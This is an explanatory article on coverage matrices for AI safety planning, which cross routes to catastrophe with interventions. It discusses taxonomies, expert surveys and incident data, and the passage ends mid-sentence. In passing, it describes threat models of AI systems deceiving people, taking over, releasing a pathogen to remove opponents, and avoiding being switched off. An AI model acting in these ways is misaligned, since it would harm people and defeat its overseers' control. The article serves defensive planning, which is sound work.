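# Coverage matrices in AI safety planning: tabulating which interventions address which routes to catastrophe

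## What a coverage matrix is and what it is for

A coverage matrix is a table for planning work on the dangers of artificial intelligence. Each row is a route, a causal path from the development or use of AI to a catastrophe, such as a pandemic that someone starts with an AI system's help. Each column is an intervention, anything a funder could pay for or a government could enact to make a route less likely or less harmful. Interventions include research agendas, policies and physical defences, so one table can include both a project on why AI systems deceive people and a law on DNA synthesis. Each cell records whether, or how well, an intervention addresses a route. In the simplest version, a cell is either ticked or empty, and a row with few or no ticks is a gap.

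Researchers and funders use such tables, or parts of them, to find neglected routes and to decide what to support. A funder almost always backs several interventions together, as a portfolio, and can use a matrix to check on one page which routes the portfolio reaches.

The case for looking at all the routes at once is partly arithmetic. Suppose there are $n$ routes, and route $i$ has probability $p_i$ of ending in catastrophe. Then

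$$P(\text{at least one catastrophe}) \ge \max(p_1, \dots, p_n)$$

whether or not the routes are independent. A planner who brings $p_1$ all the way down to zero still faces a total at least as large as the biggest probability that remains. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide for machine-learning researchers, give a concrete case. Even if researchers had solved alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) and every superpower had forsworn destructive AI, a rogue actor could still use AI to do serious harm. An alignment researcher may know one row of the table very well and have no professional reason to look at the others.

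The lists of possible work have also grown too long to remember. A reader of *shallow review of technical ai safety 2024* (2024), a broad survey of the field, asked for a one-screen summary, perhaps a table with the main alignment problems along one axis. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), a scan of 13 frameworks from 2023 to 2025, found 831 distinct mitigations. A table crossing them with only four routes to catastrophe would have 3,324 cells. The scan also found that people use "red teaming" (roughly, attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws) for different actions by different actors, so two tables with the same column heading may cover different things.

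*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) contains a similar table for insurance. It sets 55 AI-related perils against 26 insurance products and exclusions and gives each of the 1,430 cells one of four codes: affirmative cover, silent or grey, excluded, or no public position. If the table used only ticks, the last two codes would both be blank, and readers could not tell an exclusion from the lack of a public position.

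### Hazard analysis

The idea comes from hazard analysis, the engineering practice of working out in advance how a system could do harm. In the 1940s and 1950s, engineers working on military equipment began to fill in worksheets listing how each part might fail and what the failure would do to the rest of the system. A fuller version ranks the failures by probability and severity, so that engineers address an aircraft's landing gear before its navigation lights. These engineers could work from a parts list, which AI planners don't have.

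Hendrycks and Mazeika carried this vocabulary over to AI safety. They define a hazard as a source of danger with the potential to harm, and a failure mode as a particular way a system might fail. For an intervention, a failure mode is a condition under which it stops giving protection; for monitoring software, an intruder with the access to switch it off would be one. They also break risk down with an equation,

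$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability},$$

where the multiplication signs only indicate that the factors interact. Their illustration is a leak from a chemical plant. The owner can use less dangerous chemicals, build far from where people live, or give the workers protective clothing. Each measure lowers a different factor, and all three would earn the same tick in a row for chemical leaks.

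An appendix to the guide comes close to a coverage matrix in words. Hendrycks and Mazeika go through eight hazards and name, for each, which of twelve research directions could help. Set out as a table, their prose looks like this:

| Hazard | Research directions they name | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | Cyberdefence; better decision-making by leaders; cooperative AI; anomaly detection | 4 |
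| Enfeeblement (people hand over so much that they can no longer govern themselves) | Value clarification; moral decision-making; power aversion | 3 |
| Eroded epistemics (propaganda and persuasion damage collective reasoning) | Honest AI; better decision-making by leaders | 2 |
| Proxy misspecification (an AI pursues a flawed stand-in for what people want) | Adversarial robustness; anomaly detection; moral decision-making; value clarification | 4 |
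| Value lock-in | Moral decision-making; value clarification; interpretable uncertainty; cooperative AI | 4 |
| Emergent functionality (abilities or goals nobody planned) | Anomaly detection; transparency | 2 |
| Deception | Honest AI; anomaly detection; research on hidden functions in models; cooperative AI | 4 |
| Power-seeking | Power aversion; cooperative AI | 2 |

That fills 25 of 96 cells. The table shows more clearly than the prose that anomaly detection (spotting unusual behaviour or events) and cooperative AI (systems that cooperate well with people and each other) each appear in four rows, while five of the directions appear in only one. It also reveals an omission in the summary, which lists transparency, the study of what goes on inside a model, only under emergent functionality, although the appendix describes uncovering deception as the first purpose of transparency research.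 A planner who used only the summary would therefore leave the cell for transparency and deception blank.

Hendrycks and Mazeika did not think such links were enough. They think it is a mistake to require every piece of work to address a particular failure directly, because accidents in complex systems also have diffuse causes, such as a weak safety culture, costly safety features and pressure from competitors. Their questionnaire for researchers, the "x-risk sheet", therefore has one question about the hazards a project affects directly and another about the contributing factors it affects indirectly. A matrix suits the first question much better than the second. A better safety culture at AI companies would get either a faint tick in nearly every row or no tick at all, and neither would help a planner much.

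### Several defences against one route

When a row has more than one tick, the planner is relying on defence in depth, which means having several layers of protection so that one can fail without disaster. The usual picture is a stack of slices of Swiss cheese, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) credits to Reason (2000). Each slice is a safeguard, the holes are its weaknesses, and an accident normally happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) applies this picture to AI companies, with slices that include safety culture, red teaming, anomaly detection, information security and transparency.

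The attraction is again arithmetic. If each of two layers stops nine attempts in ten, and their failures have nothing to do with each other, one attempt in a hundred gets past both. Hendrycks and Mazeika count reliability in "nines", with

$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

for a success probability $p$, so the second layer has taken the defence from one nine to two. (The gain shrinks when both layers depend on the same condition and can fail at once, a common-cause failure.) The alternative is to look for one extremely dependable technique. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* rejects that approach on the ground that no single technique available guarantees a high enough level of safety.

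The Swiss cheese model corresponds to a single row of the matrix, showing the layers of defense against one route to catastrophe. Defenses that keep a terrorist from causing a pandemic, however many there are, will not stop a general from using AI to take over a government. A matrix shows the defenses against several routes together, including some that address more than one route.

Some layers only start to work after the others have failed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that frontier AI will cause some incidents even with safeguards in place, so its priorities include incident response and society's ability to recover from disruption. The value of such a layer depends heavily on the row. Hendrycks and Mazeika extend their risk equation by dividing by the ability to cope, and add that this ability may be zero once people lose control of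 a powerful AI system. Stocks of vaccine and protective equipment would get a tick in the pandemic row, but it is hard to name an equivalent for an AI takeover.

### Attention coverage and protective coverage

A filled cell can indicate either attention coverage or protective coverage. Attention coverage is how much work or text people direct at a route, whether or not it lowers the risk. Protective coverage is how much an intervention would lower the route's probability or severity. Most published tables measure attention, but people tend to read them as if they measured protection.

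*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) is a good example, partly because it is open about its method. It sorts a year of research into about 70 agendas, then lists thirteen core problems in alignment with the number of agendas that bear on each, from 0 to 29. These counts may not show which problems are well defended and which are neglected, because the labels are the compilers' "best guess" about which problems an agenda would affect if it succeeded, as the review's *Methodology* page explains. An agenda with a 1% chance of success counts as much as one that already works, and the 29 agendas may all be attempts at something nobody yet knows how to do.

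Scope also distorts the picture. The compilers confined themselves to technical work and left out misuse, policy and resilience, among other things. A pandemic row added to their list would therefore have few entries, however much biosecurity work was going on elsewhere. Search effort affects the counts too. The 2025 edition has about 800 links, against about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The compilers attribute the rise to searching harder and to growth in the field, neither of which shows whether the risk went down.

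Attention is still a useful measure, partly because anyone can count papers or grants, whereas estimating protection requires judging what would happen with and without the intervention. Counts are also decent evidence of crowding, and Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that one more researcher can expect to achieve less on a crowded problem. But heavy attention doesn't show that a route is under control, since a route with a single proven defence can be safer than one with thirty promising but unproven research programmes.

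### An invented example

A small made-up matrix shows how the reasoning usually goes. It has four routes:

- AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control against the wishes of the people who built them.
- AI-enabled pandemic, in which someone uses AI to make and release a dangerous pathogen.
- Seizure of power by a small group that uses AI to do what once took the cooperation of many people.
- Gradual loss of human influence, in which people hand over work and decisions bit by bit until they have little say left, without any single moment of takeover.

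The planner has five interventions. Alignment training tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, so it gets a tick against takeover. Monitoring deployed AI gets ticks against both takeover and the pandemic, because it could catch a system working against its operators or a user asking for help with a pathogen. Biosecurity, which includes screening DNA orders and detecting outbreaks early, gets a tick against the pandemic. Checks on concentrated power are laws and institutional rules that stop a few people from commanding powerful AI alone, so they get a tick against power seizure. Research on gradual loss of influence gets a tick against that route.

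| Route | Alignment training | Monitoring of deployed AI | Biosecurity | Checks on concentrated power | Research on gradual loss of influence | Ticks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | ✓ | ✓ | | | | 2 |
| AI-enabled pandemic | | ✓ | ✓ | | | 2 |
| Seizure of power by a small group | | | | ✓ | | 1 |
| Gradual loss of human influence | | | | | ✓ | 1 |

The row totals are 2, 2, 1 and 1. A reader might too readily conclude from them that takeover and pandemic have a second line of defence but power seizure and gradual loss of influence do not, and that the next funding should go to the last two routes.

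That may be right, but the ticks are not enough to establish it. A funder needs to know the marginal value of each option, which is the risk reduction gained by adding one more unit of funding to what is already in place. Hendrycks and Mazeika tie marginal impact to three factors: importance, neglectedness and tractability. A count of ticks is only rough evidence of neglectedness, since one tick may stand for a large programme and another for two people with a grant. The table doesn't show importance until each row has a numerical weight for how probable and severe that route is. It doesn't show tractability either, since research on gradual loss of influence would get the same tick whether the researchers had a promising plan or no idea where to start.

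## Choosing the routes and the interventions

The row totals in the invented example (2, 2, 1 and 1) depend on the planner's decision, before ticking anything, to list four routes. Someone with the same worries and the same five interventions might have listed three routes, or ten, and found gaps in different places.

Writers don't agree on a list of routes to catastrophe. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, surveys how others divide the subject and calls their choices "fairly subjective". One list has two entries, decisive disasters and damage that accumulates. Another has six, sorted by who is accountable, so it separates criminals who turn AI into a weapon from states that do.

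### Four ways to divide the danger

Many lists sort routes by the source of the harm. Chin mentions a version with four headings: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In misuse, a person sets out to do harm with AI. In misalignment, the AI system acts against its developers' intentions. Mistakes are accidents, and structural risks come from pressures among many people and organisations, with no single culprit. The headings help a planner work out who could act, since a company can cut off a malicious customer but needs a different response when its own system is the problem. They also reveal that the invented example has no row for accidents, such as a dangerous pathogen escaping from a laboratory that used AI for legitimate research.

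The drawback is that the headings are broad. Misuse covers both the pandemic and the seizure of power, which share almost no defences. Chin's approach has a similar problem, although it describes each risk along seven dimensions, such as whether the harm is intentional and whether a human or an AI causes it. AI-enabled surveillance that props up an authoritarian regime gets much the same description as a biological weapon, even though DNA screening, a defence against biological weapons, would do nothing about surveillance.

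A planner can instead sort by outcome, with rows such as pandemic, war and the collapse of infrastructure. This suits people who would have to deal with the results, whatever the cause. It can also reveal defences that work against more than one source. In Chin's scenario for a sudden loss of control, the AI makes bioweapons. A pandemic row would cover both the AI's pathogen and a terrorist's, so the planner may notice that biosecurity could also help against a hostile AI, which the invented matrix doesn't show. But sorting by outcome hides the cause. Alignment training would get a tick in the pandemic row because of the AI-made pathogen, and a reader could easily suppose that it also stops terrorists.

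Full scenarios are more concrete. For each of six risks, Chin names a hazard, an event and a consequence, then draws the steps between them. In the biological case, someone develops and releases a biological design tool, a malicious actor uses it to design, produce and release a biological agent, and people fall ill. Every step is a place to intervene, whether by limiting what the tool can do or by slowing the pandemic afterwards. The diagrams also show where there are few places to intervene. For the sudden loss of control, Chin puts nearly all the countermeasures early, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. But each scenario is only one path among many, as Chin acknowledges. A defence that breaks one chain may do nothing about a close variant, and there are too many variants to give each its own row in a table.

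Researchers often prefer to sort by obstacle, meaning whatever stands in the way of a solution. The thirteen core problems in *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* are obstacles in this sense. An obstacle such as "nobody can reliably tell whether an AI system is hiding its aims" is close to a research brief, which is convenient for a funder of research. But a table of obstacles would not record which routes to catastrophe removing each one would help against. Removing the obstacle above, for example, might help against takeover but do nothing about the gradual loss of human influence. The table would also omit routes where people know what to do but have not done it.

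A coverage matrix probably works best when each route combines a source and an outcome. For example, "Someone uses AI to start a pandemic" specifies who causes the harm and what the result is, but leaves open the steps in between.

### Testing a list of rows

A good list of routes puts no catastrophe in more than one row, leaves out no large catastrophe, keeps its rows at roughly the same level of detail, and includes a row for routes that nobody has named yet. Published lists don't meet all four conditions. The best-known one is a useful example because its compilers openly acknowledge their compromises.

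*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) combines existing lists of AI risks. Its March 2026 version draws 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and places 1,506 of them (87%) in 24 subdomains under seven broad domains. The rest were too vague to place or did not meet the compilers' definition of a risk. The classification is called the MIT risk taxonomy after the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where several of the compilers work.

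They developed the 24 subdomains from a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models. They tried to sort the collected risks into its six areas and changed the categories whenever risks did not fit. The risks that most often did not fit concerned the safety of AI systems themselves, attacks on AI systems, and competition or failures of governance. A planner who had used the six original areas as rows would have had no proper place for an AI takeover. That list is not unusually narrow, because the average framework in the collection covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. So it is worth checking a draft list against several others before treating it as complete.

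The four invented routes correspond only loosely to the MIT subdomains:

| Route in the example | Nearest MIT subdomains |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values; AI possessing dangerous capabilities |
| AI-enabled pandemic | Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm; AI possessing dangerous capabilities |
| Seizure of power by a small group | Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits; disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale |
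| Gradual loss of human influence | Loss of human agency and autonomy; economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |

The level of detail is uneven for this purpose. One subdomain covers everything from cheap malware to nuclear weapons, while three cover discrimination and toxic content. That may suit a company auditing ordinary products, but a planner concerned with catastrophes would want to split the weapons subdomain several ways and could probably do without the other three.

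"AI possessing dangerous capabilities" appears twice in the table because it overlaps with related risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate the 24 risks, and had to explain how this risk differs from "weapons and cyberattacks". The weapons category covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm, while the capabilities category covers abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. The researchers concede that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

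If a coverage matrix has separate rows for AI takeover and pandemics, a pandemic caused by a hostile AI could fall under both. DNA screening would then get two ticks for preventing one pandemic, and anyone who later attached probabilities to the rows might count the same deaths twice. Slattery and colleagues assign each risk to its single most relevant subdomain, which avoids duplicates but relies on the coder's judgement. A matrix needs a rule that other people can apply. In this example, it works to classify the catastrophe by whose purpose it serves. Releasing a pathogen goes under takeover if a hostile AI does it to get rid of its opponents, and under pandemic if a terrorist does it. A general who uses AI to overthrow a government goes under seizure of power, and a decline that serves nobody's purpose goes under gradual loss.

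Slattery and colleagues also made a second taxonomy, of causes, in which every risk has exactly one value for who caused it, whether they meant to, and when. This is possible because "Other" is an allowed value. For the question of who caused the harm, 21% of the coded risks were labelled "Other", either because the description was unclear or because people and AI systems caused the harm together. "Other" here covers risks that are hard to classify, not dangers that nobody has thought of.

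Routes that the list misses need a row of their own. One of the lists in Chin's survey includes "harms yet to be identified" as an entry, and Saeri and colleagues admit that some catastrophic scenarios do not fit any of their 24 categories. Only general measures, such as the ability to notice trouble and respond to it, could get a tick in such a row. In the example, the planner puts this row below the four named routes and leaves it out of the count, mostly as a reminder that the table is incomplete.

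### Competitive dynamics and other amplifiers

A race between companies or states to develop and deploy AI is an amplifier, meaning a condition that makes several routes to catastrophe more likely or more severe, rather than a separate route. The MIT taxonomy gives these competitive dynamics their own subdomain, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* makes "AI race" one of its four main headings. But under the MIT definition, racing makes developers more likely to "release unsafe and error-prone systems", and those systems still have to do the damage somehow. They could, for example, help a terrorist make a pathogen or take over.

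Experts who rated the 24 risks counted the same kind of death under two of them. A comment on competitive dynamics included suicides linked to chatbots, because competition pushes companies to keep users engaged. A comment on loss of human agency also included suicides, because people had come to depend on AI for emotional support. One expert revised their scores for competitive dynamics after deciding that quite severe scenarios could be traced back to it, through cut corners on safety and pressure to deploy.

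A little algebra shows what goes wrong. Suppose that a race happens with probability $r$, and that route $i$ has probability $a_i$ without a race and $b_i$ with one. Then the probability of the route is

$$p_i = (1-r)\,a_i + r\,b_i = a_i + r\,(b_i - a_i).$$

The race's contribution, $r(b_i - a_i)$, is already part of $p_i$, so a separate row for racing would count it twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $r$ is 0.5 and that a race raises the probability of takeover from 2% to 6% and of a pandemic from 1% to 3%. The two routes then have probabilities of 4% and 2%, of which racing contributes 2 points and 1 point. Adding a racing row with those 3 points would bring the column total to 9% instead of 6%.

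The racing row would also make some interventions look narrower than they are. A treaty that halved the chance of a race would bring takeover down from 4% to 3% and the pandemic from 2% to 1.5%, so it deserves a tick in both rows. In a table with a row for racing, it would probably get a single tick, opposite racing, and look less useful than monitoring. The better place for an amplifier is among the columns, as the target of interventions that can earn ticks in many rows. (Amplifiers also make routes rise and fall together, which engineers can represent in a fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine.)

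A fair objection is that racing can lead to disaster directly. Chin draws a path from an AI race to heightened tension between countries and then to war, without any AI system malfunctioning or falling into the wrong hands. That path deserves a row if the planner thinks it large enough, but the row should be called "war brought on by an AI race", since the war is the catastrophe. To test a doubtful row, the planner can write out how it would lead to people being harmed without going through another row. "Governance failure", also among the 24, generally fails this test. One of the experts called it a direct cause of other harms, including racing, so it amplifies racing, which is itself an amplifier. "Lack of transparency or interpretability" is better described as an obstacle.

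### Choosing the columns

For the columns, the nearest thing to a ready-made list is the MIT mitigation taxonomy of December 2025, which *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* presents. Its compilers sorted the 831 mitigations they had found in 13 frameworks into four categories and 23 subcategories, with 16 items left over:

| Category | Some of what it contains | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | Board structure, whistleblower protection | 248 |
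| Technical and security | Model alignment, protection of models from theft | 101 |
| Operational process | Testing and auditing, staged deployment | 295 |
| Transparency and accountability | Incident reporting, access for outside researchers | 171 |
| Unclassified | "Avoiding hype", safety culture | 16 |

The researchers tried sorting mitigations by the risk each one addresses, as a planner might expect, and also by stage of risk management, by who acts, by stage in the life of an AI system, and by whether the target is the technical model or human behaviour (the "socio-technical" distinction). They built on a combination of the last two because it could classify the largest share of the mitigations.

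They do not explain why sorting by risk did worse. One likely reason is that measures such as incident reporting apply to many risks and do not clearly belong under any one of them. Another is that many mitigations are listed without a stated purpose. Seven of the 13 frameworks explicitly link their mitigations to risks, two do so implicitly, and four, including the *International AI Safety Report 2025* and California's Senate Bill 1047, do not do so at all.

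This taxonomy therefore provides the column headings for a matrix, but anyone building one has to fill in the cells. Its compilers call matching mitigations to risks a critical next step. The seven frameworks that explicitly link mitigations to risks contain 539 of the 831 mitigations. Their links are a starting point, though they record only what someone hopes a measure will do. One framework, for example, links "implement AI alignment validation system" to the risk of AI pursuing its own goals.

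The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the group behind both taxonomies, says it wants responses that people can compare and match to specific risks. According to its *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (2026), researchers can now open any subdomain in a web tool and see the related risks, incidents and governance documents side by side. A long list of documents there would indicate only attention coverage.

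Sorting the columns independently of the risks also prevents rows from getting ticks automatically. If each column were named after the risk it addressed, the ticks would run down the diagonal and no row would be empty. The invented example has this flaw, since a column called "research on gradual loss of influence" is almost certain to have a tick in the row for gradual loss of influence. A heading that described the work, such as "measuring how often people overrule AI advice", would let readers question whether the tick was deserved.

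The tests for rows also apply to columns. The documents in the scan mostly concern organisations that develop or deploy the most capable AI systems, and none of the 23 subcategories is for screening DNA orders or detecting outbreaks. A planner who used the subcategories as columns would have no biosecurity column, and the pandemic row would depend almost entirely on what AI companies do.

The level of detail also matters when choosing interventions. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* lists 127 mitigations under testing and auditing and 9 under model alignment. If every mitigation became a column, auditing would look about fourteen times as well supplied as alignment, although "model alignment" covers a whole field of research and an audit procedure may fill half a page. The paper warns that frequency need not reflect importance or adoption. Its taxonomy is also still a draft, so it would be unwise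 to rely on the exact category boundaries.

Safety culture is hard to use as a column because it does not easily translate into separate actions, which is also why it ended up among the 16 leftovers. Training for managers, or protection for staff who report problems, would be easier to use.

### How gaps depend on row boundaries

Write $T_i$ for the set of interventions with a tick in row $i$. If the planner merges rows $i$ and $j$, and ticks the new row whenever an intervention helps with any part of it, the new set is $T_i \cup T_j$, and

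$$|T_i \cup T_j| \ge \max(|T_i|, |T_j|).$$

A merged row has at least as many ticks as any of the rows that went into it. When a row is split, each part keeps some or all of the old ticks and gains none. A planner can therefore remove gaps by merging rows, and may create them by splitting rows, without changing anything in the world. Merging all four invented routes, for example, would leave a single row with five ticks.

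Smaller changes can also alter the conclusion. Power seizure and gradual loss have one tick each. Both involve most people losing their say over what happens, so a planner might reasonably merge them into "loss of human power". The merged row would have two ticks, one for checks on concentrated power and one for research on gradual loss, and the table would no longer have a gap.

Splitting the pandemic row can reveal a gap in a route that had looked well covered. Saeri and colleagues note that their weapons category puts state weapons programmes together with lone actors who misuse off-the-shelf AI. Suppose the planner separates pandemics started by individuals or small groups from those started by states. Monitoring and biosecurity both still apply to the first row. A state could run its own AI model beyond the reach of any company's monitoring, so monitoring loses its tick in the state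 row. The state could also make its own DNA to avoid screening, but early detection of outbreaks would still help, so biosecurity keeps its tick. The state row is left with only one tick.

| Version of the rows | Ticks in each row | Rows with one tick |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Takeover 2, pandemic 2, power seizure 1, gradual loss 1 | Power seizure, gradual loss |
| Power seizure merged with gradual loss | Takeover 2, pandemic 2, loss of human power 2 | None |
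| Pandemic split by perpetrator | Takeover 2, small-group pandemic 2, state pandemic 1, power seizure 1, gradual loss 1 | State pandemic, power seizure, gradual loss |
| Sorted by source of harm | Misalignment 2, misuse 3, structural 1 | Structural |

It is therefore worth recounting under a few different row boundaries before acting on a gap. If the gap disappears in a recount, the planner should not fund anything based on the count alone and should look again at what the interventions do. Here, the merged row has two ticks, but neither intervention covers both halves of it. Laws about who may command powerful AI would not help much if millions of people were willingly handing over decisions, and research on that slow process would not stop a coup. The planner has good reason to split the row again, and can defend the two original gaps with an argument about the routes.

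Splitting a row is useful when the new rows would have different ticks. Dividing the pandemic row into viruses and bacteria would probably give both rows the same two ticks, so the extra row would add nothing. Dividing it by perpetrator is useful because a state can get around defences that would stop a small group.

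## Deciding what goes in each cell

After choosing the rows and columns, the planner has to fill in the cells. The invented matrix uses ticks, which commit the planner to very little. A cell could instead hold a count of papers or laws, a score for how deeply a document covers the route, the share of experts who expect the measure to work, or an estimated percentage cut in the route's probability. Each of these is a stronger claim than the one before it and needs better evidence.

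Every entry also needs to state the condition under which it holds. In the example, alignment training has a tick against AI takeover. This could mean that the training companies use today already makes takeover less likely, or that a method researchers are still looking for would do so if they found it. The planner can distinguish the two by writing "as deployed today" or "if the research succeeds" in the cell. Without that, readers will probably mistake some hoped-for defences for existing ones.

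### Ticks, counts and depth scores

A tick means only that the intervention affects at least one step on the route. The planner should be able to name that step; for example, monitoring could catch a request for help with a pathogen. A tick can't show how often the intervention works or how easily someone could get round it. The labels in the Shallow Review are ticks that assume the research succeeds, and they are its compilers' best guesses.

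A tick can't show harm either. A law that put all powerful AI under one government agency might make an AI takeover less likely but a seizure of power by people more likely. In a table of ticks, the second effect would appear as a blank, so a planner who uses ticks should also allow minus signs.

A count is justified if someone else could repeat the search and get roughly the same number. This requires a list of the places searched, the dates, and a rule for what counts as one item. Even then, the count measures only attention, and a low count can be hard to interpret. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) list unresolved problems at each stage of managing risk from the most capable AI systems. They warn against assuming that an area with few listed problems is in good shape, since people may not understand it well enough to identify its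 problems.

A depth score improves on a count because ten passing mentions no longer outweigh one detailed plan. Researchers have used such a rubric on US federal documents. A simple version might give 0 for no mention, 1 for a mention, 2 for a specific measure, and 3 for a measure with a deadline and someone responsible for it. To trust the scores, a planner needs evidence that two people who score the same text separately mostly agree.

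But a high score only describes what a document says, and the measure may be impossible to carry out or may be ignored. Ziosi and colleagues use three labels for their open problems. Some problems persist because scientists don't agree on what to do, some because AI companies' practices clash with established risk management, and some because people agree on what to do but do it badly or not at all. A measure could score 3 in a government strategy and have any of these problems. The planner might put the label next to the score, since more research would help with the first kind but probably do little for the third.

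### Counting responses to real incidents

Most lists of mitigations come from documents about what people should do. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) looked instead at what people did after something had gone wrong. They gathered 9,705 news articles about AI incidents from three public databases and used a language model to extract the responses each article reported. The final dataset has responses from 6,893 articles.

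They then tried to fit the responses into the MIT mitigation taxonomy, and added categories for those that didn't fit. The 23 subcategories became 32. Four of the additions are whole new categories: restricting or withdrawing a system, legal and regulatory enforcement, financial and market measures, and "avoidance and denial". The language model assigned 23,994 labels in all, up to five per incident, and 9,629 of them (40%) went to the new subcategories. (The 67% increase in the abstract is the number of new labels divided by the number of old ones. The number of subcategories grew by 39%.)

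This is useful for choosing columns. When AI causes harm, people do seek court orders, pay compensation and take products offline, and a planner working only from the original taxonomy could easily overlook these responses.

Popchanovska and colleagues classify what the articles report. They don't test which responses worked, although the study's title suggests they do. They don't compare incidents that got a response with similar ones that didn't, or check whether the same failure happened again. One of their examples is an article whose headline was that the YouTube Kids app was still showing disturbing videos. It yielded nine mitigations, including an apology and a statement that YouTube acts quickly when it finds inappropriate content.

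Denial is an even clearer case, because Popchanovska and colleagues classify it as mitigation but define it as a strategy for limiting liability, not for reducing the harm. A planner who copied their totals into a matrix would count every company's denial of responsibility as protection.

Testing whether penalties deter a harm requires an estimate of how often it would have happened without them. For example, courts have penalized lawyers for submitting documents with citations invented by AI. Two New York lawyers were fined $5,000 in total in 2023, and further penalties followed in Texas in 2024 and in Utah and California in 2025, the largest being $31,000. The fines clearly did not end the practice. They may still have prevented many more cases, but a list of incidents can't show whether they did.

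Planning for catastrophes is also difficult because there are no past AI takeovers to study. Incidents with chatbots can show whether companies switch off a system that misbehaves, but that is relevant to takeover only if the system hasn't taken steps to avoid being switched off.

### The share of experts who expect a measure to work

When there is no record of results, the planner can ask experts. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 experts and got complete answers from 76. The experts considered 27 measures that developers of large AI models could take, and four risks named in the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors such as power or digital networks; damage to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, along with other serious threats to public health; and harmful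 bias and discrimination. Crossing the measures with the risks gives a matrix of 108 cells.

For each cell, the experts said how far they agreed that the measure "would effectively reduce" the risk, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They could also answer "I don't know" or "not feasible". The entry is the percentage who agreed, somewhat or strongly. Uuk and colleagues single out eight measures that did well on these ratings and that experts often included when asked for their best combination of ten:

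| Measure | Agreement across the four risks | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|
| Safety incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% | 21 |
| Third-party audits of models before deployment | 62–87% | 25 |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 70–86% | 16 |
| External assessment of companies' testing procedures | 63–83% | 20 |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% | 9 |
| Risk-focused governance, such as a chief risk officer | 59–79% | 20 |
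| Intolerable-risk thresholds that trigger a halt | 51–78% | 27 |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% | 33 |

The 91% figure shows how many experts agree, not how large an effect they expect. Suppose that 90 out of 100 experts think measure A would cut a risk by 2% and the other ten think it would do nothing. Fifty think measure B would cut the same risk by 40%, and fifty think it would do nothing. The average expected cut is 1.8% for A and 20% for B. A planner who ranked the measures by agreement would choose A, even though experts on average expect it to cut the risk by about a tenth as much as B.

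An earlier pilot by Uuk and colleagues came closer to assessing the size of effects. Fifteen people at a conference rated 37 measures, and a majority did not call any of them "extremely effective", even though the instructions allowed that rating for measures that left some risk. The sample is tiny, but the result is a reason not to read the later percentages as evidence of large effects.

The experts also rated an ideal version of each measure. Uuk and colleagues told them to assume that the law required it, companies carried it out well, and a competent regulator was in charge. This is a sensible way to ask about the measure itself, but the percentages don't describe how much protection the measures provide today. Several participants said the results depended on big "ifs", and Uuk and colleagues accept that the survey may overstate what some measures would achieve in practice. One pilot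 participant thought audits were powerful only if a model that failed one could not go on sale. An audit without that consequence would appear under the same column heading but provide much less protection.

Experts may also approve of a measure across many rows because they like it in general. Agreement on whistleblower protections varied by only 9 points across risks as different as discriminatory software and biological weapons. The protections could be useful against all of these risks, since an employee can report almost any kind of danger. But experts who favor them in general might give similar answers for every risk, and the percentages would look the same either way. The 33-point spread for filtering is better evidence that the experts considered each risk separately.

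Only 8% of respondents worked in industry, against 17% of those invited, so the survey may have missed some practical objections. The percentages for every risk include all 76 experts, although only about 12 specialised in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Because the rows came from the AI Act, the survey doesn't cover AI takeover or gradual loss of influence.

The written comments are arguably more useful than the percentages for filling a cell. Experts noted that if a model is released in stages, a malicious user could wait for the full release. Several thought that assessments before deployment would work better for concrete dangers, such as biological weapons, than for diffuse ones, such as damage to democracy. Participants also asked for more specific scenarios, such as a state developing a new pathogen or a small group retraining a model for malicious purposes. This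 supports splitting the pandemic row by perpetrator before asking anyone to rate a defence.

No later survey seems to have repeated the exercise measure by measure and risk by risk. The closest is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), in which 53 experts rated technical research areas from a list of 105. They rated an area's importance by how far they agreed that solving its main problems and putting the solutions into use would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. This rating explicitly assumes that the research succeeds. The experts also rated tractability, meaning whether $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

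O'Brien and colleagues rank the areas by "promise", which is the average importance score multiplied by the average tractability score. The top area, forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow, scored 5.00 for importance from three people and 4.25 for tractability from four, so its rank depends on only seven ratings. Respondents also chose which fields to rate, and many of those invited had written leading papers in them, so enthusiasm for their own subject may have raised some scores. The product isn't an expected reduction in risk, because tractability here means measurable progress in two years, which may fall far short of a solution. The scores are also for harm from AI in general, so a planner still has to decide which rows they belong in.

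### Percentage cuts

The most ambitious entry is a percentage cut in the route's probability. If the route has probability $p_0$ without the intervention and $p_1$ with it, the cut is

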